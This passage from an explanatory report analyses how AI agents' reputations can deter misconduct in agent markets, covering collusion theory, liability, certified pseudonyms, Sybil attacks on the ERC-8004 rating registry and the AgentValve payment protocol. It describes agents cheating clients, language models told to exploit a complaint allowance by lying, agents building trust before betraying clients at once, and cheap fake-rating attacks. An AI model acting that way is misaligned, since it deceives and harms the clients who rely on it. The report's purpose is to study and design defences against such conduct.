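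This applies a result about firms that compete with each other in several markets. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studies when competing in several markets helps firms collude, meaning cooperate at their customers' expense. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) recounts their "irrelevance result", under which multimarket contact makes no difference if the markets are identical and the firms have perfect information.

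When two fixed partners have a discount factor of 0.4, cooperation is worth 1.67 and cheating is worth 2. For a developer with 1,000 such agents, the totals are about 1,667 and 2,000. If only one agent cheated and every client then stopped cooperating, the developer would get 1,001 today and nothing afterwards, which is less than it would get from cooperation. Cheating becomes profitable once at least 667 agents cheat. A developer that can change every agent with one update may find this no harder to arrange than cheating by a single agent.

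Linking can help when agents differ. Suppose the discount factor is 0.6, the translation agent trades every day and the summarising agent trades every second day. Permanent cooperation is worth 2.5 to the translation agent and 1.56 to the summarising agent, while cheating is worth 2 to each. Judged separately, only the translation agent would cooperate. If clients punish both agents whenever either one cheats, the developer compares a total of 4.06 from cooperation with 4 from cheating, so both agents cooperate. Thomas describes the same effect for firms, which can use the spare deterrent in one market to support cooperation in another.

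*Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* finds another exception, which is that linking always helps if each additional unit of profit is worth less to a firm than the one before, for example because of taxes or difficulty raising money. Such a developer gains less from each additional agent that cheats, but if it lost all its business, it would lose the income it values most.

Apart from these exceptions, a developer's name deters misconduct better than its agents' names only if it is worth more than all of them combined. In the table, replacing 1,000 agents' names costs 1,200, while replacing the developer's name costs 50,000. If replacing the developer's name cost 1,200, the developer could make all its agents cheat, gain 2,000, and start again under a new name with a profit of 800. A company with one anonymous product might be in that position, but one with long contracts and many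 other products has much more to lose.

### Punishing error rates

Linked punishment does much more harm when honest agents make mistakes. Suppose two agents each have a one-in-four chance of making an error, and clients drop an agent that makes one. With separate records, the chance that clients keep both agents is 9/16, the chance that they keep only one is 6/16, and the chance that they drop both is 1/16. If an error by either agent makes clients drop both, the chance of keeping both is still 9/16, but the chance of dropping both rises to 7/16. Thomas uses these probabilities to show how linked punishment can destroy cooperation in two markets at once.

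With 1,000 agents, even very rare errors can cause this problem. If each agent has a 0.001 chance of an error per period, the chance of at least one error in a period is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Suppose clients punish an error by refusing to trade for one period. Punishing only the agent responsible excludes an average of one agent per period, while punishing the whole group after any error excludes an average of 632.

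Clients should therefore respond to the rate of errors, for example by punishing the developer only after more than five errors in a period. If the errors are independent, honest agents would exceed that limit about once in 1,700 periods, while a developer that made 50 agents cheat would always exceed it. A developer that made only two agents cheat in each period would exceed it about once in 53 periods. But over 100 periods, its agents would produce about 300 bad results, far more than chance could plausibly add to the 100 expected from honest agents. Clients therefore need to count errors over short periods to catch sudden fraud and over long periods to catch small, steady fraud.

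*Multimarket Contact, Imperfect Monitoring, and Implicit Collusion* (Matsushima, 1998) gives theoretical support for judging many results together. Firms that cannot monitor each other perfectly fall short of efficient cooperation if they meet in only one market, but they can come close to it if they meet in enough markets. Thomas finds that linking two markets can fail if bad results too rarely happen by chance. Firms in his model reduce the penalty after a bad result in one market and increase it after bad results in both. A firm can then cheat in one market and expect to avoid the larger penalty, because a bad result in the other is unlikely.

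An allowance for mistaken complaints protects honest agents, but a dishonest developer can exploit it. Honest merchants kept all their sales under the penalty that Yang and colleagues designed, but only 89% when the allowance was removed. In a separate calculation, a merchant that lied only as often as the allowance permitted caused consumer harm of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rose to 0.125 when mistaken complaints were four times as common. Language models told to exploit the allowance were much less successful, because they lied too often and lost their reputations.

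These calculations become less reliable if agents share a model. A fault in it might cause no errors for 999 periods and then one error by each of 1,000 agents in the next period, which still gives each agent an average error rate of 0.001. Clients who only counted errors could not tell this failure from deliberate fraud. Punishing the developer might still be justified, since it was best placed to find the fault, but the penalty should not be set as if there had been 1,000 separate decisions to cheat.

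### Deployers that share a model's name

A widely used model can give all its deployers a common reputation. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) studies groups whose members have individual records that outsiders see imperfectly. Because misconduct may not appear in those records, outsiders also judge a member by the group's past behaviour.

The 1993 version of Tirole's paper describes three kinds of member: those who always behave honestly, those who always cheat, and opportunists, who cheat when it is profitable. Suppose 50% of a model's deployers are always honest, 10% always cheat and 40% are opportunists, and a tenth of deployers leave and are replaced each period. If a deployer has ever cheated, each new client has a 50% chance of finding out. Clients give large jobs only to deployers they think are at least 85% likely to behave well.

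If all the opportunists behave honestly, a deployer with no known misconduct is 94% likely to behave well, so clients trust it. If all the opportunists cheat, the figure is only 65%, and clients give every deployer small jobs. Either situation can last. Suppose large jobs pay a deployer 3 more per period than small ones, cheating gains 1, and the discount factor, including the chance of leaving, is 0.85. An opportunist that clients would otherwise trust expects to lose 0.85 × 0.5 × 3, or about 1.28, by cheating. That is more than it gains, so it stays honest. An opportunist that clients already distrust loses nothing by cheating, so it cheats.

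Suppose that, in a single period, a flaw in the model makes cheating so profitable that every opportunist does it. They have no reason to stop afterwards, because in this version one past offence is as likely to become known as many. Even if every opportunist that joined later were honest, clients would distrust the deployers for nine more periods. But a new opportunist that stayed honest during those periods would give up cheating gains worth 5.1 for future benefits worth at most 2.3, so it cheats too, and trust never returns. With these values, a single period of perfect enforcement would not restore trust either.

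Tirole also considers a firm that can dismiss workers it catches doing bad work, but whose customers see only its average quality. A developer can similarly withdraw its model from deployers that cheat. This threat is weaker when the model has a bad reputation, because access to it is then worth less to deployers. Tirole concludes that if lax management has ruined a firm's reputation, the firm's only chance of recovery may be to dismiss everyone, including the honest workers. A developer could instead withdraw the model and release it under another name, an option that Tirole does not consider. This would let honest deployers keep using the model, but it would also give dishonest ones a fresh start.

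### News coverage as a penalty

People who have never dealt with a developer may learn about its conduct from the news. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) recount how Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The story spread through social media and then the press, and Google adjusted the feature.

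Their model has a population of developers and a population of users. Making a safe product costs a developer 0.1 more than making an unsafe one, and the developer earns 0.4 whenever a user adopts its product. Users can adopt everything, refuse everything or follow one of two media outlets. One outlet investigates developers and is right 90% of the time, but following it costs 0.1. The other is free and gives random advice. The table shows what a user gains or loses on average with these values.

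| User's choice | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| Follow the reliable outlet | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| Follow the random outlet | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |

If every user follows the reliable outlet, a safe developer earns 0.26 and an unsafe one earns 0.04. But the payoffs imply that following the outlet is users' best choice only when about 41% to 82% of developers are safe. Below that range, users do better by refusing everything. Above it, they save money by adopting everything, and an unsafe developer then earns 0.4 while a safe one earns 0.3. More developers become unsafe, users return to the reliable outlet, and the cycle starts again.

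Correia da Fonseca and colleagues assume that users and developers gradually switch to strategies that earn more. Out of 1,172,286 combinations of starting strategies, 38.6% led to a market where every developer was unsafe and every user refused to adopt. Cooperation also broke down when safety cost developers more than about 0.25, or when the reliable outlet cost users more than about 0.35. In simulations with smaller populations, where players sometimes tried a strategy at random, the market could recover even after starting with no cooperation.

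These results support news coverage as a partial remedy. The model covers only harm to users, so developers lose nothing when their products harm other people. It also assumes that each user follows only one outlet and that neither outlet is biased. Renaming would not help an unsafe developer in this model, because the outlets report what developers are doing now. For the same reason, a developer faces no penalty for past misconduct once it starts acting safely.

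*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), a related study that includes regulators, finds that media investigations of developers can lead to safe products and user trust even without effective regulators. When language models played the study's game, those acting as users always adopted AI because adoption was always beneficial in that set-up. Their behaviour is therefore no evidence that users would abandon an unsafe developer.

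### When legal liability is needed

A developer's reputation matters to it only if people who could affect its business respond to its misconduct. If one of its agents breaks into an organisation that has never been a customer, the developer may lose little business, however great the damage. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can make it take that damage into account. If r is the chance that it has to pay damages D, the condition for profitable misconduct becomes

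G > β(pL + rD).

For example, suppose misconduct would earn a developer 20, cost it business worth 15 and do 1,000 worth of damage to outsiders. Even if clients always find out promptly, reputation alone does not deter it. A 5% chance of paying for all the damage adds an expected cost of 50, which is more than enough to deter it. But if the developer has only 10 to pay with, liability adds an expected cost of only 0.5, and misconduct is still profitable. Such a developer may also lose little by changing its name, so both deterrents can fail for the same companies.

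*Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal repeatedly with a developer and choose when to adopt its system and how often to check its output. The developer's payoffs include penalties for unsafe behaviour. Strong penalties make safe development more attractive over time, while weak ones can let unsafe strategies survive or even dominate. Users may therefore still need someone to enforce penalties, even if they can check the system and stop using it.

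Assigning liability also requires deciding who was responsible. Suppose the translation agent invents a clause in a contract and the client loses 100. The developer blames the deployer's prompt, which told the agent never to leave a gap. The deployer says the model should have reported the missing text, and both companies say the client should have had the translation checked. All three claims may be partly true. The outcome alone does not show whether the agent was incompetent or followed bad instructions. Sourbut and colleagues find that agents' capabilities are much harder to infer from limited observations than their preferences are.

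If each party can pass the blame to another, nobody may prevent the harm. Suppose preventing it would cost the developer 4, the deployer 10 and the client 30, and a developer found at fault owes 100. If the client can prove the developer's fault in only 3% of such cases, the developer expects to pay 3 in damages and saves money by doing nothing. The deployer can make a similar calculation, and the client may have relied on both companies to prevent the harm.

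The law could instead let the client recover the whole loss from either company and leave the two companies to share the cost. If clients succeeded in half of such cases, the companies would together expect to pay 50, so they would have good reason to agree that the developer should spend 4 on prevention. The developer should not always end up paying, though, because deployers would then have less reason to write careful prompts. To share the cost fairly, the companies would need to know which model version and prompt the agent had used. They hold the logs that record this and the client usually does not, so a court could presume that a company is at fault if it fails to produce them.

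Clients can leave a developer over misconduct without waiting for proof or a court decision. But they may blame the company whose name they know best, which could be the developer even when the deployer was at fault. Liability is slower, but it can correct that mistake and compensate people who were never customers. It also survives a change of name if the court can still trace the agent to a person or company with money to pay.

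## Tying a record to someone who cannot start again

A market may only need to know that the person behind an agent has not traded there before under another name, whereas a court has to find that person. Friedman and Resnick propose a way to guarantee this to a market without publishing anyone's identity. An intermediary certifies at most one name for each participant in each market, or "arena". They call these names once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. Participants can still create any number of ordinary names, but others treat those names with suspicion.

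### Why one certified name is enough

Suppose agents follow the localized punishment strategy when they deal with certified names and always send junk to ordinary ones. A newcomer with a certified name can't be a returning cheat, so veterans don't need to collect dues from it. They do careful work for it from the first day.

If the data-cleaning agent cheats, it can keep its certified name and accept junk for one period, or switch to an ordinary name and receive junk for as long as it stays. When a tenth of agents leave each period, a cheater still there in the next period expects −1 + 9 = 8 from keeping the name and 0 from switching, so it keeps the name and takes the punishment.

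With the same turnover and a 1% error rate, the average payoff is about 0.98, compared with about 0.93 when newcomers pay dues. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, the stable value returns to 1, as if nobody could change names. Certified names are voluntary, but an agent that refuses one shows that it wants to be able to abandon its record, so in equilibrium nobody uses an ordinary name.

This works for both large and small participants, which no single entry fee could do. A laboratory whose jobs are 100 times as large as a hobbyist's gains 100 by cheating but loses 200 in the punishment period, or 180 after allowing for the chance that it leaves first. Certified names can also deter an agent that gains 2 from cheating a careful partner, which one period of dues could not do. The market can punish that agent for two periods, giving it an expected loss of 3.42, without treating any newcomer worse.

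Certificates work only if clients act on them. If clients treated every name alike, nobody would have a reason to apply for a certified one, much as a good label was worthless to the learning agents that ignored labels.

### Certifying a name without seeing it

The simplest intermediary would keep a list of who holds which name, and participants would have to trust it to keep the list secret. Friedman and Resnick use blind signatures to reduce the trust required, and explain them with carbon paper. An applicant types a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, confirms that this person has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the applicant takes out and shows to others.

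In the electronic version, the new name is a public key and arithmetic replaces the envelope. This example uses RSA, a common signature scheme, with numbers far too small to be secure. The intermediary publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the 7th power and taking the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and again taking the remainder after division by 33, which gives back the signed number.

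1. The translation agent's owner creates a new pair of keys for the agent. The public key is 5.
2. She picks a random number, 2, and cubes it to get 8. She multiplies 8 by 5 to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. She sends the 7 to the intermediary in a message signed with the key for her true identity.
3. The intermediary checks her signature and its list of past applicants. It then signs the 7, which gives 28, and sends that back.
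4. She divides 28 by her random number, 2, and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5.
5. The agent shows clients the 5 and the 14. They cube 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so they know that the intermediary certified this key. The agent signs its messages with the matching private key to prove that the name is its own.

The intermediary knows the owner has a certified name, but it has seen only 7 and 28. Any other usable key could have produced the same 7 with a different random number, so the 7 doesn't help it work out which name is hers.

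The certifier could still guess from the timing who holds which name. If one person applies on Monday and one new certified name appears on Tuesday, that name probably belongs to that person. Friedman and Resnick advise participants to wait a random length of time before using a new name.

Blind signatures also make it hard to replace a lost key. The intermediary doesn't know which name to cancel, so if it issues a second name to everyone who reports a loss, cheats will report losses too. If it refuses, an honest owner who loses a key is permanently excluded.

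Two intermediaries serving the same arena must share their lists of applicants, or a cheat could get a name from each. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the right to be the sole intermediary, with regular audits to check that the winner issues only one name per person.

Somebody must also decide how wide an arena is. Friedman and Resnick ask whether it should cover eBay's Beanie Baby auctions, all of eBay or every online auction. A wider arena gives clients more history to judge and leaves a cheat fewer places to start again, but it also connects activities that people may want to keep apart. One of their examples is a seller of sex toys who also sells children's toys. Similarly, an owner of AI agents might not want a client to discover that they also work for the client's competitor.

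### What a program can be tied to

The scheme assumes that every applicant has a true identity and can't easily get another. Software has no such identity, because new keys take almost no effort to create and anyone with a program's files can copy it. The intermediary therefore has to count something outside the program, such as people or companies. It could also demand a deposit for each name, like the stakes discussed earlier, but this makes extra names expensive without limiting their number.

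If the intermediary limits certified names by person, it needs a rule for someone who runs 100 agents. The agents could all trade under the owner's one certified name and share a single record. If the market instead allows ten certified names per person, an owner can ruin the record of one and start again up to nine times.

#### Counting bodies

Phone numbers, credit cards and home addresses are unreliable ways to tell people apart. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, point out that one person can have several of each, and even several passports, while some people have none. Internet addresses are even less reliable. MIT owned a block of about 16.8 million addresses, and its students rigged an online poll in 1999 by voting repeatedly. People who share one address through their internet provider may be unable to vote because a neighbour already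 has.

Ford and Strauss propose counting bodies, since everybody has exactly one and it can't be in two places at once. Local groups hold "pseudonym parties" on the same day every year. Anyone can turn up without giving a name and get a certificate and a hand stamp. The stamp takes a few days to wear off, which stops people from collecting a second certificate elsewhere. The certificate is a slip of paper with a login for the organisers' server, and the holder can use it to open one account on each participating service.

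Holders have to trust the server to keep secret which accounts belong to the same certificate, but it can't reveal their names because it never had them. Services also have to trust the organisers, because dishonest organisers could print extra certificates for themselves. Ford and Strauss compare the organisers' task to running an election, which typically cost $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries.

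Banning an account keeps its holder out of a service until the next party. This is a strong deterrent for most of the year, but a cheat banned the day before the party loses only a day. A longer-lasting certificate would deter cheats more, but it would make people who missed a party wait longer for the next one.

#### Credentials for people, models and companies

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person and has received only one such credential from the issuer. The issuer might be a government that checks documents or a company that scans eyes. With suitable cryptography, the holder can prove this to a market without giving a name and can use unrelated pseudonyms in different markets. Applicants don't have to wait for an annual event, but people without the right documents can't apply, and others may not want to have their eyes scanned.

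A developer could also sign an agent's ID, as proposed by Chan and colleagues, so that clients could check who had issued it. But a developer can sign as many IDs as it likes, so its signature doesn't limit how many an agent can have. The signature discourages fresh starts only if the developer refuses to issue new IDs to cheats, or if clients hold an agent's misconduct against the developer, which has the drawbacks described in the previous section. Anyone who builds an agent on a freely downloadable model may have no developer to sign for it.

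A market that deals only with verified companies can sue them and look up their history. Small owners may not have a company, though, and a large owner can form a new one whenever it needs a clean record. The market could identify the people who own each company, but it would then again need a reliable way to tell people apart.

| What the name is tied to | What a fresh start costs | What others learn | Who may be shut out |
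|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym-party certificate | A wait of up to a year, or the price of someone else's certificate | Clients learn nothing about the person, but the server can connect accounts | People who can't attend |
| Personhood credential | The price of someone else's credential, or a second issuer | The issuer usually knows who has a credential, but clients need not | People who can't or won't meet the issuer's requirements |
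| Developer's signature | Whatever the developer demands | Who vouches for the agent | Agents without a recognised developer |
| Verified company | The cost of forming another company | The company's name and often its owners | Hobbyists and informal businesses |

People can lend or sell most of these credentials. Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be very reluctant to let others use their true identity, but someone who never trades in a market gives up little by selling a certificate for it. If such certificates sell for $50 and a cheat has a 90% chance of staying in the market, having to buy one deters the cheat from misconduct that gains less than $45. An entry fee of $50 would deter the cheat equally, but honest owners would have to pay it too, whereas with certificates they get their one name almost free.

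A certified name also doesn't prevent its holder from returning under an ordinary one. This is harmless if clients look for certificates, but an autonomous agent that hires the cheapest bidder might never check.

### Why an average can't survive fake raters

A market that limits how many names each person can use also limits how many times that person can rate. Without such a limit, one person can outvote any number of honest clients by rating under many names.

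ERC-8004's registry doesn't calculate an official score for an agent, but it has a function that averages the ratings from whichever reviewers the caller selects. According to the standard, an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and other services are expected to do the filtering. Xiong and colleagues show that one reviewer can wipe out a plain average, because a rating can be almost any number, positive or negative. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0.

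Capping ratings at 100 prevents this attack, but not a slower one. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings needed to raise the average to a target τ is

n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings that average 70 needs 4 × 20/10 = 8 more perfect ratings to reach 90. Most agents need fewer because they have few ratings. Among agents with ratings on a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each blockchain would reach 90 with one more perfect rating.

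Xiong and colleagues recommend the median instead, because an attacker then has to supply about half of the ratings to control the result. This is a real obstacle only if raters are scarce. If an agent has nine honest ratings, ten fake ones are enough to set the median. At the typical price of a rating on Base, those ten would cost less than three cents.

#### What no formula can fix

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, prove that the problem goes beyond averages and medians. They consider any rule that turns a network of ratings into scores, and call it Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by adding fake identities. Their result is that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof. As Traupman explains, a rule is symmetric if relabelling the participants doesn't change their reputations. Such a rule looks only at the pattern of ratings and gives no participant a special position.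 (A rule that gave everybody the same score would be an exception, but a useless one.)

For example, suppose a market has 100 agents and the summarising agent has the highest score. The data-cleaning agent's owner creates 100 new names and has them give each other the same ratings the real agents gave each other. The market now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric rule has to give the copy of the summarising agent the same score as the original. If the real agents had posted 1,000 ratings, copying them on Base would cost about $2.70, plus the cost of setting up the accounts.

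The solution is to give up symmetry and measure trust from a particular starting point. The translation agent could start with the agents it has dealt with, then consider the agents they trust, and so on. No one the translation agent trusts has links to the fake half of the market, so the fake agents get no score, however much they praise each other. Cheng and Friedman describe rules of this kind, based on paths and flows through the network, and give conditions under which they are Sybil-proof. Feldman and colleagues had already used a flow-based rule for file sharing.

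Stannat, Ileri and colleagues prove that a result by Seuken and Parkes (2011) does not hold under a more rigorous definition of what an attacker gains. That result seemed to show that rules with three particular properties can't prevent highly profitable Sybil attacks. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues also propose a minimal set of requirements for resisting such attacks.

These rules have two drawbacks for a large market. Different clients see different scores for the same agent, so the market cannot publish a single score for each agent. An honest newcomer also looks like a member of the fake half until someone risks dealing with it, so it faces much the same difficulty as a newcomer that has to pay dues.

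### What the ratings on ERC-8004 look like

The three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents by 13 May 2026, when Xiong and colleagues' data end. The table gives the main results. BSC stands for BNB Smart Chain.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
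| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Few of the registered agents seem ready to provide a service. On Ethereum, 53% have no registration file. The second row counts agents whose file follows the standard and lists at least one address where others can reach a service. The paper's abstract calls these addresses live, but the analysis shows only that the files list them, so the share of working agents could be lower than this row suggests. On BSC, most agents have a valid file but list no service. A single template describing a trading agent accounts for about 49,000 registrations, almost all of them on BSC.

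#### How the study flagged reviewers

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same first source of funds. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put all three in one group. They also joined groups on different blockchains when the same address appeared in both. They ignored first payments from smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) because they regarded such contracts as shared infrastructure.

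Grouping reviewers by their source of funds can wrongly link independent ones, because one exchange may have sent them their first coins or one platform may have paid their first fees. The method can also miss people who work together, or a single owner who funds each wallet from a different source.

The study's method missed at least one group. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract, so the main rule did not count them. Each posted ten ratings of 100 for ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. The researchers found them only by tracing the contract payments separately. To estimate how often the method errs in either direction, they would need a sample of reviewers with known owners, which is hard to get on an anonymous registry.

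The behaviour of the largest groups supports the flags. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder posted 21,863 ratings for 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. People forming their own opinions would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but an automated monitoring service might, and the standard explicitly allows ratings for things like uptime. The evidence for coordination is therefore stronger than the evidence for fraud. Reviewer percentages on BSC are also based on small numbers, as 59.2% is only 45 of 76 reviewers.

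The flagged ratings also do not always raise an agent's score. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by a median of 9.1 on BSC. Some owners may be attacking competitors, but scripts that give scores of 70 regardless of quality would have the same effect.

#### Ratings without transactions

Reviewers seldom showed that they had dealt with the agent they rated. On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent anyone the kind of payment that agents there usually accept.

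A payment field alone would not solve this, because the registry doesn't check what reviewers put in it. On Base, 92.6% of ratings that claimed a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard require a verifiable payment or task for each rating. An owner could still pay its own agent from a second wallet and get most of the money back. Each fake rating would then cost only the transaction fees, unless the registry also limited one funder's influence.

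The proposed limit would make influence depend on the principal, not on the number of accounts. The registry would group reviewers by common funding or by a verified identity and cap each group's weight. Grouping by funding needs no identity documents, but it would treat all the customers of one exchange as a single group with one small vote, and careful attackers would learn to fund their wallets separately. Verified identities would avoid both problems but would cause the exclusions described above.

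Faking a score is cheap compared with the money agents handle. Among agents on Base to which the researchers could attribute payments, the median agent had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of one rating. But an attacker who changes a score doesn't collect that money. The attacker's profit depends on how many clients choose agents by score, which the study did not measure.

#### Why this is not a measurement of whitewashing

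The flags identify suspected Sybil reviewers, not agents that dropped a bad record. To measure whitewashing, researchers would have to find agents that received bad ratings and stopped trading, then show that their owners came back under new names. Funding trails might help, but researchers would first need ratings reliable enough to show which agents had misbehaved.

Most owners also have no record to escape yet. Only about 5% of registered agents on Ethereum and BSC have any ratings, compared with 56% on Base. Because one false rating can ruin an agent's average rating, some owners who do change names may be honest ones escaping an attack.

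The closest evidence concerns agents that trade on more than one blockchain. Xiong and colleagues looked at 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base and found almost no correlation (0.05) between their scores on the two. Each blockchain keeps its own ratings, and an agent's links to its other registrations are voluntary and unverified. An owner with a bad record on Base can therefore register on BSC and leave out the link, much as a cheat could move between arenas in Friedman and Resnick's scheme.

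### Limiting payments instead of counting ratings

The AgentValve protocol (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses trust measured from a starting point to limit payments in agent markets where anyone can create an identity. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to certain others, and a payment can go through only if there is enough unused trust along paths from the payer to the recipient.

Suppose two honest agents each trust the data-cleaning agent with up to 10, and nobody else trusts it or its owner's other agents. The owner can create thousands of names and have them trust each other with millions. But any path from an honest client to one of those names has to use one of those two links of trust, so honest clients can never have more than 20 at risk with the owner at once.

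A payment goes through the following steps:

1. The client's software searches the network for a route with enough trust. It does this outside the blockchain, where computation is cheap.
2. A smart contract checks the route, pays the provider and reserves the same amount of trust along the route, so that no other payment can use it.
3. The client reports on the work. If the report is good, the contract releases the trust and adds a direct link from the client to the provider for the amount of the payment. If it is bad, the contract permanently removes the reserved trust. If it is neutral, or if the deadline passes without a report, the contract releases the trust and adds nothing.

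#### What a new name is worth

A newcomer has no links, so a fresh name is useless at first. To get started, a provider can pay a non-refundable fee and receive an equal amount of trust from a "TrustRoot", an agent the protocol assumes is honest. A provider that pays 10 for its trust, steals one payment of 10 and comes back under another name has to pay 10 again, so it gains nothing.

That conclusion depends on the victim complaining in time. If the client hasn't noticed the theft by the deadline, the contract restores the trust and the provider can steal another 10 without paying a new fee. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a longer deadline would lock up honest clients' trust for longer.

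The amount at risk also grows with good conduct. After one satisfactory job worth 10, the provider has 10 from the TrustRoot and 10 from the client, so it can steal 20. The limit caps what clients can lose at any one moment, but not their losses over time. A patient owner can build up trust through honest work and then betray all its clients at once, as in the model of Gatta and colleagues.

#### Tests against Sybils and hostile buyers

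To test the protocol, Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between 29 January and 2 August 2026. They added up to 10,000 Sybil identities to selected parts of it. Under the protocol, honest clients could lose no more than the original limit. Under two comparison rules, which added up either positive ratings or the value of reported transactions across the whole market, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of identities, so 10,000 identities put 10,000 times as much money at risk.

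This confirms that the software matches the proof. The size of the advantage means less, because the researchers chose comparison rules that place no limit on fake identities. The test also doesn't show how clients would decide whom to trust, since the researchers inferred the trust links from past payments.

A hostile buyer can also pay honest providers and give some of them bad reports, which destroys trust that honest agents had extended to each other. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by allowing at most H links in a path, so that each unit hostile buyers pay to honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 units of trust between honest agents. With a limit of eight links, each unit paid destroyed an average of 3.6 units of trust in the Ethereum network. The damage reached the maximum of seven in an artificial network that the researchers designed as a worst case. This maximum doesn't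 account for refunds, through which the buyer might recover some of its money.

A buyer can do harm without any bad reports by repeatedly reserving trust along a route and letting the deadline pass, which keeps honest clients from using that trust. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

#### How many honest payments get through

Protection against Sybils is of little use if honest clients can't pay the providers they want. The researchers tried 100 payments between agents in the Ethereum network. For 44 of them, there was not enough trust between the two agents by any route. AgentValve allowed 41 payments with paths of up to six links and at most four paths per payment. It allowed 50 when these limits were raised to ten links and eight paths.

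AgentValve did much better on an artificial network of 8,192 agents, where it allowed 85% of payments under the tighter limits and all of them under the looser ones. But each agent in that network had six outgoing links, compared with an average of about 1.5 in the Ethereum network. Zhang and colleagues expect real markets to become denser as they grow. That is plausible for agents with many clients, but a market that keeps attracting newcomers will always have some agents with hardly any links.

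Fees depend on the route. A payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21 to process when the client already trusts the provider directly. This could be the usual case, since about 87% of the transfers in the researchers' data were between parties that had dealt with each other before. The most complicated route they tested, with eight separate paths of eight links each, would cost about $0.67 to $3.36 at the same prices. A client that hires a stranger for a one-dollar job could therefore pay more for the protection than for the work.
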